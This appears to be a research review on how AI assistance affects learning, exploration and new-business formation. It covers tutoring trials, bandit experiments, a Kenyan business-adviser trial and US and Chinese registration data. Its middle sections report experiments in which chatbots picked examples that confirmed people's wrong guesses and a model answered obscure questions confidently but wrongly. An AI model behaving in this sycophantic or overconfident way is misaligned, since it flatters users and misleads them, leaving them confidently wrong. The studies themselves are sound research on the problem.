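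- In Munich, programming students did better on a 90-minute exercise with AI but learned no more than students without it.
- In a ten-session trial, novice programmers aged 10 to 17 did no better on an immediate test after using AI, but did somewhat better on one task a week later.

The pool includes the Turkish trial but not studies of working professionals or of people recruited online from the general public, so it excludes the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin. The average therefore applies to students, for whom AI has helped learning more often than it has harmed it.

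Some experiments find no clear effect either way. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tested people on a game in which players try to hold the most discs. AI improved their play while they had it. In later rounds without it, they held only 0.25 more discs per game than people who had never had help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who had used AI still rated their own success in those rounds significantly higher.

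### Answers, prior skill and time

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered people towards different uses of the same AI, which avoids the bias that arises when people choose how to use it themselves. In four of them, steering people to work with the AI instead of handing it the task raised their scores when they later worked without it. The Turkish tutoring version raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations compared with ordinary GPT-4, and requiring people to take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14. The other two successful experiments used written guidance and a structured sequence of prompts.

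The two exceptions suggest that the method of steering matters. The Munich students learned no more from a tutor designed to guide them than from ordinary ChatGPT. At the University of Nottingham, written advice led students of Esperanto to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but their exam scores didn't improve.

Restricting access can also limit learning. Economics students in Berlin gained 0.34 standard deviations when they could consult an AI tutor throughout a study session. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes first gained 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

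The evidence on prior skill is less consistent. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with one or three revealed objects, people with low first scores asked for the three-object help on 37 percent of puzzles, compared with 22 percent for people with high first scores, and they asked sooner. In the final phase, the stronger half placed 5.19 objects per minute and the weaker half 2.63, a wider gap than without AI (4.82 and 3.36). Each half had only about 21 people, so the wider gap could be partly due to chance.

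Studies of working adults have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. In another, adults with less education kept some of their gains after losing the AI. Beginners often gain most while they have an assistant, as UNDP noted of call-centre staff, but these results don't show a general pattern in who keeps the gain.

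Time spent may explain several of the conflicting results. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes also cite, the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users got the same scores. Students weren't randomly assigned to work quickly, so the fast finishers may also have cared less about learning.

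Students in the Middlebury experiment had little incentive to hurry, because they gained little by leaving early. Many students use AI to save time, though, and whether they learn more or less depends on what they do with that time. Contractor and Reyes therefore don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

Together, the randomised comparisons give good reason to think people learn more when they still have to do some of the reasoning. They don't support a rule that hints are always safe or that answers always do harm.

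### If the AI stays available

Outside experiments, people can usually keep using their AI. The baker in the first section could explain five of ten sales records before she used an assistant. A year later, she could explain eight with it and four without it. Even if she had the assistant only 30 percent of the time, she would average 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2, slightly more than before. By this measure, a modest loss of unaided skill hardly matters.

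Liu and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, that people can leave fractions to a calculator. They reply that a child who never masters fractions and reading can't reach the skills that build on them, such as algebra and critical reasoning. This is a good argument about children, but it is weaker for the adults in their experiments, most of whom presumably learned fractions years ago.

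For adults, a better reason to care about unaided skill is that assisted performance can depend on it. Suppose the baker's assistant explains seven of the ten records correctly by itself, and she catches one of its three mistakes, so together they get eight right. If she loses the ability to catch that mistake, they get seven, even though the assistant is always available. She may also have to supply facts the assistant doesn't have, such as that it rained on Saturday or that a regular customer complained.

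Neither Liu and colleagues' experiments nor the puzzle study with one or three revealed objects could test whether people who had relied on the AI can catch its mistakes. Liu's assistant had the solutions, and the puzzle study's simulated AI was always right. Researchers could add a stage in which the AI comes back with a few planted mistakes. If people who had relied on it caught as many as everyone else, their lower unaided scores would matter much less, but if they caught fewer, keeping the AI available wouldn't solve the problem.

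How long any loss lasts is also unknown. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, and say the effect could fade within hours or build up with daily use. Li and colleagues followed classes for a term, but few classes used the tools more than once. Evidence on professionals who have used AI routinely, including physicians, comes mostly from records rather than randomised trials, and a later section covers it.

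The stakes were low as well. Someone who skipped a fraction problem got the same pay and finished sooner, so skipping may have been a sensible use of time. A baker whose rent depends on Saturday's sales has more reason to persist, but she also has more reason to avoid risky trials.

Above all, researchers set most of these tasks and already knew the right answers. People who experiment have to decide what is worth trying and judge the result without an answer key. A closer test of that ability would give people a small budget for three trials of their own choosing, give some of them an assistant, and then offer everyone money for a fourth trial without it. The researchers could record who accepted, what they chose to try, and whether they changed their plans after a disappointing first result.

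## Experiments on what people choose to try

Some experiments come closer to this test. Participants choose among options with unknown results, look for a hidden rule, propose their own explanations or run real businesses. Researchers have several ways to measure how much participants explore, and each can mislead.

The simplest measure is how often a person switches options in a bandit task, where she repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs she doesn't know. In a task with ten options and 70 choices, someone who tries every option once and then stays with the best makes nine or ten switches. Someone who alternates between the same two options makes 69, yet learns nothing about the other eight. Counting the distinct options each person tried would show that the first explored more.

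In tasks where people look for an explanation, researchers can count the hypotheses a person tests and check how much those hypotheses differ. A baker who believes that adding plums makes buns sell better, and who sells plum buns on three Saturdays, has tested one hypothesis three times. For groups, researchers measure how similar people's ideas are.

### When good advice reduces learning

Suppose the baker has ten Saturdays left in the season. Her plum bun earns 50 every Saturday. She has never sold a rye loaf, which has a 30 percent chance of earning 80 every Saturday and a 70 percent chance of earning 30 every Saturday. The loaf's expected earnings per Saturday are 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45, so an assistant that maximises the coming Saturday's earnings recommends the bun.

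If she would otherwise have tried the loaf, the advice raises her expected earnings that day from 45 to 50, but she learns nothing about the loaf. Trying it once and then keeping whichever product earned more would bring in, on average,

0.3 × (10 × 80) + 0.7 × (30 + 9 × 50) = 576

over the season, compared with 500 for ten Saturdays of buns. Following the advice every week therefore gains her 5 on the first Saturday and leaves her 76 worse off by the end. On the last Saturday the same advice would be right, because she would have no time left to use what the loaf taught her.

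An assistant can avoid this mistake by giving extra credit to unfamiliar options. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, tested such advice online and analysed results from 587 people. Participants chose among ten boxes 70 times per task. Each box had its own average payoff, usually between 40 and 60 points, and individual payoffs varied around it. Everyone did three tasks alone. In three more, some people saw a recommendation before each choice, while a comparison group continued alone.

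The algorithm recommended the box with the highest score, where

score = estimated payoff + φ × uncertainty about the estimate

and φ sets how strongly the algorithm favours the unfamiliar. Take a familiar box with an estimate of 55 and an uncertainty of 3, and an untried box with an estimate of 50 and an uncertainty of 10. When φ is 0.4, they score 56.2 and 54, so the algorithm recommends the familiar box. When φ is 3.3, they score 64.9 and 83, and it recommends the untried one.

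| Advice | Switches per task | Average points per choice | Choices that matched the advice, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 58.9 | – |
| Exploitative (φ = 0.4) | 14.6 | 60.4 | 57 |
| Balanced (φ = 1.4) | 16.7 | 60.8 | 54 |
| Exploratory (φ = 3.3) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 35 |

The exploitative advice cut switching by about a third and raised earnings, and the balanced advice had similar effects. The exploratory advice had no statistically significant effect on switching or earnings.

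People earned more, so switching less was hardly a loss here. Bao and colleagues note that people often explore at random, although they would learn more by trying the options they know least about. But the algorithm remembered every result and knew how the payoffs were distributed, which a baker's assistant would not. The researchers also never took the advice away, so the study doesn't show whether people had become better or worse at exploring alone.

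People were less willing to accept advice to try something new. Some of the difference in the last column arises simply because an exploitative algorithm often recommends the box a person would have picked anyway. But people also agreed more often with algorithms that explored less than they did, and the researchers suspect that consistent recommendations seem more expert. The published version, *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm‐Guided Exploration* (2025), warns that advice can make behaviour less diverse if people ignore its unfamiliar suggestions. In the 2022 figures, only the exploitative and balanced advice reduced switching. An assistant's designers may therefore find it easier to discourage exploration than to encourage it.

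### An AI that agrees with the first guess

In a bandit task, people see a payoff after every choice, but outside the laboratory they usually have to explain the result too. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a well-known test of how people do this in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the hidden rule. They often guess something narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by 2", and test it with examples that fit, such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is broader, these examples fit it too, so people never find out that their guess is wrong.

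In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to guess a hidden rule about three numbers, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, a chatbot gave them an example, and they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
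|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guess, and both groups became more confident.

This can happen even to someone who reasons correctly. Suppose a person knows that the numbers run from 2 to 20 and that the rule is either "even numbers in increasing order", which 120 examples fit, or "even numbers that go up by 2", which only 8 fit. She thinks the two rules are equally likely and guesses the narrower one. If she believes the examples are random, seeing 8-10-12 makes the narrow rule 15 times as likely as the broad one and raises her confidence in it from 50 to about 94 percent. But a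 chatbot that picks examples to fit her guess would show her one like this whichever rule was true, so her confidence should have stayed at 50 percent. If the broad rule were true, a random example would expose her mistake 112 times in 120.

Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the results don't show that people find fewer rules with AI than without it. People working alone also tend to look for confirming examples. The comparison between ordinary GPT-5.1 and random examples was exploratory, and 16 percent of the random group left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of the group that saw confirming examples. Because the chatbot chose every example, the experiment tested how people interpret evidence more than how they choose what to test.

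The mechanism would apply to a baker who tells her assistant that rain ruins her sales and asks for examples from her records. She may get a list of wet Saturdays with poor sales. If she instead asked for ten Saturdays picked at random, before mentioning the rain, she would be much more likely to find out if she was wrong.

### Saying "I don't know"

People who think they have the answer have no reason to run a trial. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

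With no money at stake, people without AI declined to answer between 17 and 44 percent of the questions, depending on the experiment. People with AI declined between 1 and 6 percent. It made little difference whether they had to ask for the advice or it appeared automatically.

The AI users were also wrong more often. Without money at stake, they answered 9.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for people without AI, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without stakes was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

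In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining cost nothing. These stakes made AI users more accurate and, in two of the three experiments, more willing to decline, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. In the second of the three, AI users with money at stake got 16 percent of the questions right, declined 8 percent and got 76 percent wrong, losing about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI got 27 percent right and declined 41 percent, losing about 3 cents.

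The near-disappearance of "I don't know" may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had no particular reason to expect this AI to fail on these questions, and someone who usually gets good answers from a chatbot may reasonably trust the next one. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens when the advice is usually right.

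The results are still worrying for people who experiment, because the questions that most need a trial tend to be the ones nobody has written about. For example, nobody has written online about whether customers on the baker's street would buy a rye loaf. An assistant will answer that question anyway, and the baker may skip the trial because of its answer.

### Better ideas that are more alike

AI can also change the range of ideas in a group. In the best-known early result, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that AI made individual writers' short stories more creative but also more alike. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites later studies that found similar losses of variety in collaborative writing and brainstorming.

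Researchers usually measure similarity by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of all the others. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) applied this and related measures to five sets of ideas and found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than people's ideas in all five. But those models are old, and the comparison doesn't show what people would have done with the AI's ideas. Embeddings may also miss differences that human readers would notice, as *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) acknowledges. People's ideas overlap even without AI, by an amount that depends on the task, so *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) measures AI's effect against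 a human baseline.

The effect on a group also depends on how many of its members use AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define variety as the average dissimilarity between two people's answers. If a share x of the group uses the AI, then

variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × C

where H is the variety among people working alone, A is the variety among AI users, and C is the average dissimilarity between someone working alone and an AI user.

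In a large hypothetical town, each baker working alone is equally likely to sell any of five products, while each baker with the assistant is equally likely to sell either of two. A pair of bakers scores 1 if their products differ and 0 if they are the same, so variety is the chance that two randomly chosen bakers sell different products.

| Bakers using the assistant | Its two products are new to the town | Its two products are among the original five |
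|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 30 percent | 86% | 77% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

The same assistant can therefore increase variety while few people use it and reduce variety once everyone does. A study that compares only full use with no use would miss the increase.

Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and hypotheses from people recruited online, some working alone and others sharing the work with an AI. One question asked why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. In the examples they print, people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud and aliens draining the stars' energy, while all three of the AI's answers involved dark matter. Answers the AI wrote alone received much better ratings than people's, but they were also the most alike.

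Variety was higher when the AI suggested ideas and people wrote the answers than when people supplied the ideas and the AI did the writing. With AI suggestions, people wrote more varied hypotheses than people working alone, even when everyone used the AI, and their stories were only slightly less varied. Using five AI models and a range of personas instead of a single model increased variety in most arrangements. The researchers simulated different levels of AI use by mixing answers from separate groups, and nobody tested any of the hypotheses.

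*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that AI's effect on the variety of people's ideas depends on how the AI takes part. Ideas became more varied after people talked to an AI that asked them questions. An AI that made suggestions narrowed the range of ideas in a first experiment, but not in a second, in which people invented products.

*Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks* (Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the gain for individuals but didn't measure variety across people. In a laboratory in Venice, 360 people wrote about what they would create if they could make things with their thoughts. Access to ChatGPT raised their creativity ratings by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, but only people who used it gained. Ratings were highest at around eight requests, but people chose how many to make, so the number of requests may not have caused the higher ratings.

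Texts that shared more wording with the AI's replies also got higher ratings. If readers reward this overlap, each writer has a reason to borrow from the AI, even if the texts become more alike when everyone does so. A baker is in the same position if the assistant's suggestion is the best bet for her and for every other baker in town.

Groups could limit this by delaying when people see the same suggestions. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity* cites research in which groups solved problems better when their subgroups were only partly connected, because they didn't settle on one solution too early. Bakers could write down their own ideas before consulting the assistant or each other. But the delay might make the assistant less helpful, since the economics students in Berlin who had to read alone before using an AI tutor gained less than those who had it throughout.

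### A business adviser in Kenya

Having a wide range of ideas helps people little if they choose the wrong ones to try. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, who were making choices with their own money at stake. The researchers randomly gave about half of them a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other owners received business guides, which hardly anyone appears to have used.

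The researchers combined weekly and monthly profits and revenues into one index and followed the businesses for about two months after the adviser became available. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to the index. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16).

Owners whose businesses performed above the median at the start gained about 15 percent, while the rest lost about 8 percent. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent and says only that the stronger businesses "may have benefited". The evidence for the loss is stronger. After correction for multiple tests, its p-value is 0.02, compared with 0.09 for the gain. The difference between the two groups, which the researchers had planned to test, also has a corrected p-value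 of 0.02.

This is the opposite of what happened in call centres, where beginners gained most from AI. One likely reason is that a call-centre worker can usually use a suggested reply almost as it is, while a business owner has to decide which suggestions suit her shop.

The two groups of owners used the adviser in similar ways. Among those who sent it messages, the median number sent was nine for owners of weaker businesses and eight for owners of stronger ones, and the median owner in each group received 15 pieces of advice. Both groups asked about similar topics. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the gap to what owners did with the advice. Owners of weaker businesses more often cut prices or bought advertising, while owners of stronger ones made changes that suited their circumstances. For example,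 the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

The details in the online appendix fit this explanation only partly. Among weaker businesses, 41 percent of owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the adviser raised this by about 12 percentage points. But among stronger businesses, 55 percent of owners without the adviser mentioned them. Discounts and advertising therefore can't be harmful in general, but the weaker businesses may have used them badly or at the wrong time. Otis and colleagues also found that owners of stronger businesses with the adviser described their changes in less common words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests more specific ideas. The reason for the gap is less certain than the gap itself, because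 the researchers classified owners' own descriptions and didn't randomly assign the kind of advice they received.

It is also unclear from the trial whether the owners experimented more. The adviser had no detectable effect on a survey index of innovation. If two owners cut prices and both lose money at first, one may restore the old price after a week, having run a useful experiment, while the other blames the weather and keeps the discount. Two months of profit data can't fully distinguish a temporary loss from learning from a lasting mistake, but a record of what each owner tried, when she stopped and why could show the difference.

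### Teaching founders to test ideas

The Kenyan adviser supplied ideas and left the testing to the owners. Arnaldo Camuffo and his co-authors did nearly the opposite in a trial they published in 2020. It involved 116 Italian start-ups and no AI. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. Half of them also learned to work like scientists, setting out a theory of why their idea should succeed, deriving falsifiable hypotheses from it, and testing them rigorously. The other half used their own intuition to judge the feedback.

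The founders who learned the scientific approach performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but were no more likely to drop out in the early stages. Camuffo and a larger team later combined four such trials, covering 759 firms. Trained founders again performed better, but this time they were more likely to abandon their ideas. They also tended to make a few radical changes, while other founders made none or kept changing direction.

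These results support the view that people can learn to choose and interpret trials, and that they benefit from doing so. They don't show that training helps more than an AI adviser, since the Italian trials mostly involved early-stage founders, while the Kenyan owners already had customers. A direct comparison would randomly assign owners to receive the adviser, the training, both or neither. If the weaker businesses lost money with the adviser alone but not with both, poor testing would be a much more convincing explanation for the Kenyan losses.

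An AI could also do some of the teaching. Before recommending a discount, it could ask the owner how many extra sales would pay for the discount, and on what date she would end it if those sales didn't come. A shop that sells 100 buns a day at a profit of 10 each earns 1,000 a day. If a discount cuts the profit to 7 per bun, she has to sell at least 143 a day to earn as much. Writing that number down beforehand makes it harder to mistake 120 sales for a success.

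Better testing can reduce the number of businesses that people start, because founders find out sooner that an idea won't work. Cheaper trials tend to increase the number by making more ideas worth testing. A rise or fall in the number of new businesses is therefore ambiguous evidence about founders' ability to experiment.

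## Business registrations and startup data

Official statistics cover millions of people who tried something uncertain, but they can't show how carefully founders test their ideas. Americans now apply to start businesses far more often than before the pandemic, and several teams of economists have examined whether AI is part of the reason.

### From an application to a working business

The American figures come from a tax form, the application for an Employer Identification Number. Any business that pays wages needs a number, and so does a new partnership or corporation. Many people who work for themselves also apply for one, for example to open a business bank account. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* count these applications each month, leaving out those for trusts, estates and some other purposes. The table follows one month's applications, using the Bureau's *Business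 Formation Statistics Press Release* of 12 November 2026 and a figure from Duprey's *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (2026).

| Stage | October 2026 | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 501,609 | Someone applied for a number |
| Application with planned wages | 34,131 | The applicant gave a date for first paying wages |
| Projected formation | 27,867 | Businesses the bureau expects to start paying wages within four quarters |
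| Actual formation | Not yet available | Businesses whose tax records show that they did |

A "formation" here means a first payroll, so a one-person design studio that thrives for ten years without a payroll never counts. A café that hires a waiter counts even if it closes a month later. A baker who tries a plum bun in her existing shop doesn't appear in the data at any stage.

The Census Bureau's projections of new employer businesses can miss recent changes in hiring. The bureau uses each application form to estimate how likely the applicant is to start a payroll, then adds up the probabilities. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 20 percent chance of hiring and 9,000 each have a 2 percent chance. The projection is 200 + 180 = 380 businesses. If AI now lets half of the would-be employers in the first group work without employees, the true figure is 280, but the projection stays at 380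 until the bureau has payroll records that show the change. Those records arrive slowly. In February 2026, FRED's *Business Formations Within Four Quarters* series for the information sector still ended with applications from December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The bureau has already corrected for one change in who applies. It noticed a spike in applications from corporations planning to sell over the internet, checked past records and found that such businesses rarely hired anyone. In February 2026 it removed these applications from its series of applications likely to lead to a payroll.

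Duprey considers AI the most likely reason for the current boom. Applications averaged about 292,000 a month in 2018 and 2019, and the U.S. Census Bureau (2021) counted 432,101 in October 2021. But that was more than a year before ChatGPT, and about two-thirds of the rise to October 2026 had happened by then. AI is a more plausible cause of the later jump, from about 386,000 in January 2025 to 514,000 that September.

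The share of applicants who planned to pay wages fell from 12 percent in October 2021 to 7 percent five years later. The number of such applicants fell by about 35 percent, while total applications rose by 16 percent. The bureau later revises these first-published figures, but ordinary revisions would not easily explain a change this large.

### Comparing industries

Researchers can't separate the effect of AI from other changes using national totals, so they compare industries that differ in task exposure, the share of an industry's tasks that AI can do or that people use it for. Suppose AI can help with half of a designer's tasks and none of a baker's or a cleaner's. An industry whose workers are 80 percent designers and 20 percent cleaners has an exposure of 40 percent. One whose workers are 90 percent bakers and 10 percent designers has an exposure of 5 percent.

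A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in less exposed industries from the change in more exposed ones. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) reports monthly business applications for October 2022, the last full month before ChatGPT, and March 2026. Applications in professional services rose from 52,600 to 76,700. In construction, which is much less exposed to AI, they rose from 42,900 to 46,000, or 7.1 percent. If professional services had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about 56,300 applications. The actual figure was 36 percent higher, which is the difference-in-differences estimate.

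Comparing a different pair of industries gives the opposite result. Business applications grew by 6.7 percent in finance, the sector most exposed to AI, and by 14.3 percent in hotels and restaurants, the second least exposed. Gallacher therefore used all 19 sectors. On an exposure index that runs from about −2 for agriculture to 2 for finance, each additional point was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth in applications.

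This method assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI and that AI didn't affect the less exposed group. Suppose two industries, design and baking, each gain 100 new firms a year, and because of AI, ten people who would have opened bakeries open design studios instead. Design now gains 110 firms and baking gains 90. The comparison shows a 22 percent rise in design relative to baking, but the total is still 200 new firms. The estimates therefore measure differences between industries, and the effect on the total number of new firms could be smaller.

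Gallacher also found that business applications in sectors more and less exposed to AI moved together before ChatGPT. A small gap opened in early 2023, faded, then reappeared in spring 2024 and grew until March 2026. An estimate that pools all the months after ChatGPT's release is not statistically significant, which Gallacher attributes to the weak effect in the early months. The later growth is consistent with AI becoming more useful to founders as it improved.

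Remote work is a serious rival explanation. The sectors where people can work from home are nearly the same ones where AI can help, with a correlation of 0.91. When Gallacher included both measures in a comparison of 82 narrower industries, remote work was still strongly associated with growth, but AI exposure no longer was. Gallacher replies that people can do a job remotely for much the same reason that AI can help with it, because it happens on a computer, so controlling for one partly removes the other. That is fair, but it also means that comparing industries can't easily separate the two. Timing is the better argument for AI, since remote work spread in 2020 and the gap widened from 2024.

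### Smaller firms in more places

*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) uses the Anthropic Economic Index, described in the next section, to measure exposure by what people actually ask Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to do. After 2022, the number of new firms grew over 20 percent more in industries with above-median exposure than in the rest. This estimate is based on firms founded between 2020 and 2024 in Data Axle, a commercial database of American businesses.

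The 20 percent estimate is the higher of two from the same team, which got only 3.8 percent when it used Census applications. The Census data cover only about 20 broad sectors, each of which mixes exposed and unexposed industries, and this could hide part of the effect. The Census data also count applications, while the other source counts firms.

Nearly all the extra firms were small, and the number that started above their industry's median size didn't change. In a separate sample from Crunchbase, a database of innovative companies, exposed start-ups ended their first year with nearly 25 percent fewer employees than they otherwise would have, from an average of 4.6. There were enough extra firms to outweigh this drop in size, and total employment at firms less than two years old rose by about 7 percent more in exposed industries.

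The rise in new firms was larger outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the main centres of venture capital, and in counties where few people already worked in the industry. We would expect this pattern if AI replaced some of the money and specialist help that founders used to find only in a few places, but also if remote work let founders live where they liked.

Bena and colleagues looked at founders' careers to find out whether people started firms because they had lost jobs. After 2022, founders in exposed industries were more likely than before to come from fast-growing employers, and no more likely to come from shrinking ones. Their previous pay was no lower, and they were no more likely to take a pay cut when they started the firm. They were less likely to have been managers and had slightly less formal education, but had done more of the kinds of work AI can help with.

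This is good evidence against mass layoffs as the main cause, at least among technology founders. It covers only the third of Crunchbase start-ups whose founders the researchers could find on LinkedIn, and most of these firms are in information technology. Growing companies can also dismiss people, and some people may leave secure jobs because they doubt the jobs will last. Bena and colleagues cite a study by Bao, Lou and Sun which suggests that AI may have pushed displaced workers in the tech sector into starting firms.

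### Is it the cost of experimenting?

If more firms appear in industries exposed to AI, the cause could be cheaper trials, but it could also be cheaper bookkeeping or a sudden supply of investment. Edoardo Marchesi and Sixun Tang, then doctoral students at the University of Chicago, tried to separate such explanations. Their project led to *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a dissertation that tests experimentation more directly than the other studies.

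Task exposure describes what an industry's employees do, but founders have other work to do before they employ anyone. Bakeries have low task exposure because AI can't knead dough, yet it can help someone who wants to open a bakery estimate demand, cost a menu and draft a lease application. The dissertation's AI Assistance Score therefore rates each industry by how far AI can support the early tasks of starting a firm in it. The score comes from a multi-stage process in which large language models analyse entrepreneurship handbooks, business guides and case studies.

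The score could be wrong because a language model might overrate what language models can do, and a handbook might describe tasks that founders skip. A survey of 582 new American entrepreneurs provided an outside check. This is a strength because most exposure measures are based on judgments about jobs rather than surveys of people starting firms.

In industries where AI was more compatible with founders' work, firm formation rose by over 10 percent after ChatGPT's release, relative to other industries. The dissertation then compares three possible reasons:

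- AI makes it cheaper to test an idea.
- Investors move money into the industries where AI is useful.
- AI supplies skills that founders lack.

The evidence supported only the first. The rise was concentrated in industries where AI can help founders and where experimentation is critical to success. If AI merely handled paperwork, it should help people who open a franchise and already know that the product sells, as well as people who launch an unfamiliar app and have to find out.

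Invented figures show how this comparison works. Each is the growth in new firms after ChatGPT.

| | Trials matter a lot | Trials matter little |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps founders a lot | 18% | 5% |
| AI helps founders little | 4% | 4% |

In this example, AI assistance is associated with 14 points of extra growth where trials matter and 1 point where they don't. Cheaper trials would explain the 13-point difference. A general boom can't account for it, because a boom would raise all four figures.

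The result depends on how well the researcher can tell which industries need experimentation. If those industries are mostly in software, a rush to sell AI products could produce the same pattern. It is also hard to separate the effect of cheaper trials from the effect of AI supplying missing skills. A cook who can't do accounts and uses AI to cost a trial menu benefits in both ways. Finding no evidence for the skills explanation doesn't rule it out.

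New firms in the industries where AI helps were also more likely to survive, grew faster and attracted better-educated workers. The dissertation concludes that AI has lowered the cost of experimenting in a way that mostly benefits able founders. The Kenyan trial had a similar result: an AI adviser hurt owners of weaker businesses and may have helped owners of stronger ones.

Better survival is evidence against a flood of careless start-ups, but it could also result from founders testing their ideas before they register. In the option-value example, founders had a hundred ideas, of which ten would succeed. If they all register before running a trial, a hundred new firms appear in the statistics and 10 percent survive. If they run the trial first and register only the successes, ten appear and all of them survive. An AI that helps people test ideas before they register could therefore raise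 survival and reduce registrations, even if their ideas are no better than before. The American data show both more firms and better survival, so earlier testing can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it.

An earlier summary by Marchesi and Tang, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, used a different exposure measure and data that ended in the third quarter of 2023. It too found more new firms in exposed industries and no change in the rate of firm closures. Workers in AI-compatible occupations also became more likely to move into self-employment.

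### Chinese registrations

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, compared neighbourhoods instead of industries. They divided China into 166,156 cells of roughly five square kilometres and assigned over 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024 to them. A cell counted as having AI expertise if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. They compared these cells with others in the same city, so changes that affected a whole city could not explain the results.

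After ChatGPT's release, cells with AI expertise gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells. That adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6 percent of all new firms in China. The whole increase came from firms with less than 1 million yuan in registered capital, the amount that owners commit to invest. Registrations of larger firms fell. Patents in other fields didn't predict a similar rise, which suggests that AI expertise mattered beyond general inventiveness.

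A larger share of founders were new to starting firms. Cai and colleagues think AI gave these beginners know-how they would otherwise have needed experience or a partner to get. This explanation seems to conflict with the American dissertation, which found no evidence that AI works by filling gaps in founders' skills. The two studies' findings are compatible if beginners were held back mainly by the cost of a first attempt, but neither study tests that.

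Chen (2026), in a discussion of *AI as "Co-founder"*, questioned whether the increase was good news. If AI is an equaliser, it is odd that it helped most where AI experts already lived. Chen also made a rough calculation of registered capital, assuming 0.5 million yuan for each small firm and 2 million for each large one. The average cell went from 1.5 small and 2.75 large firms per quarter to 3.2 and 1.4:

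before: 1.5 × 0.5 + 2.75 × 2 = 6.25 million yuan

after: 3.2 × 0.5 + 1.4 × 2 = 4.4 million yuan

By this estimate, the number of firms rose while their registered capital fell by 30 percent. Chen asks whether AI is replacing ambitious start-ups with marginal ones, or whether this is a gold rush for easy opportunities. The calculation compares all of China before and after, so something other than AI may have caused the fall, and registered capital is a loose promise that differs from money spent. We would also expect a smaller first commitment from founders who can now test an idea cheaply. Chen asks for data on which small firms later grew, which would help decide between these readings.

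### Existing start-ups and their investors

The studies of entry don't cover what happens to people already working in start-ups. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They estimate that a start-up whose tasks were all exposed to AI would have cut employment by 8 percent, which implies a cut of about 2.5 percent at a firm with the average exposure of 31 percent.

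The cuts fell mainly on junior staff and on people who carried out other people's plans, and founders who could program cut the most staff. About half of those who left took around six months longer to find work, and many moved to jobs that paid less. The more exposed firms produced more code, became more likely to reach the top quarter for sales, and raised new rounds of investment more often.

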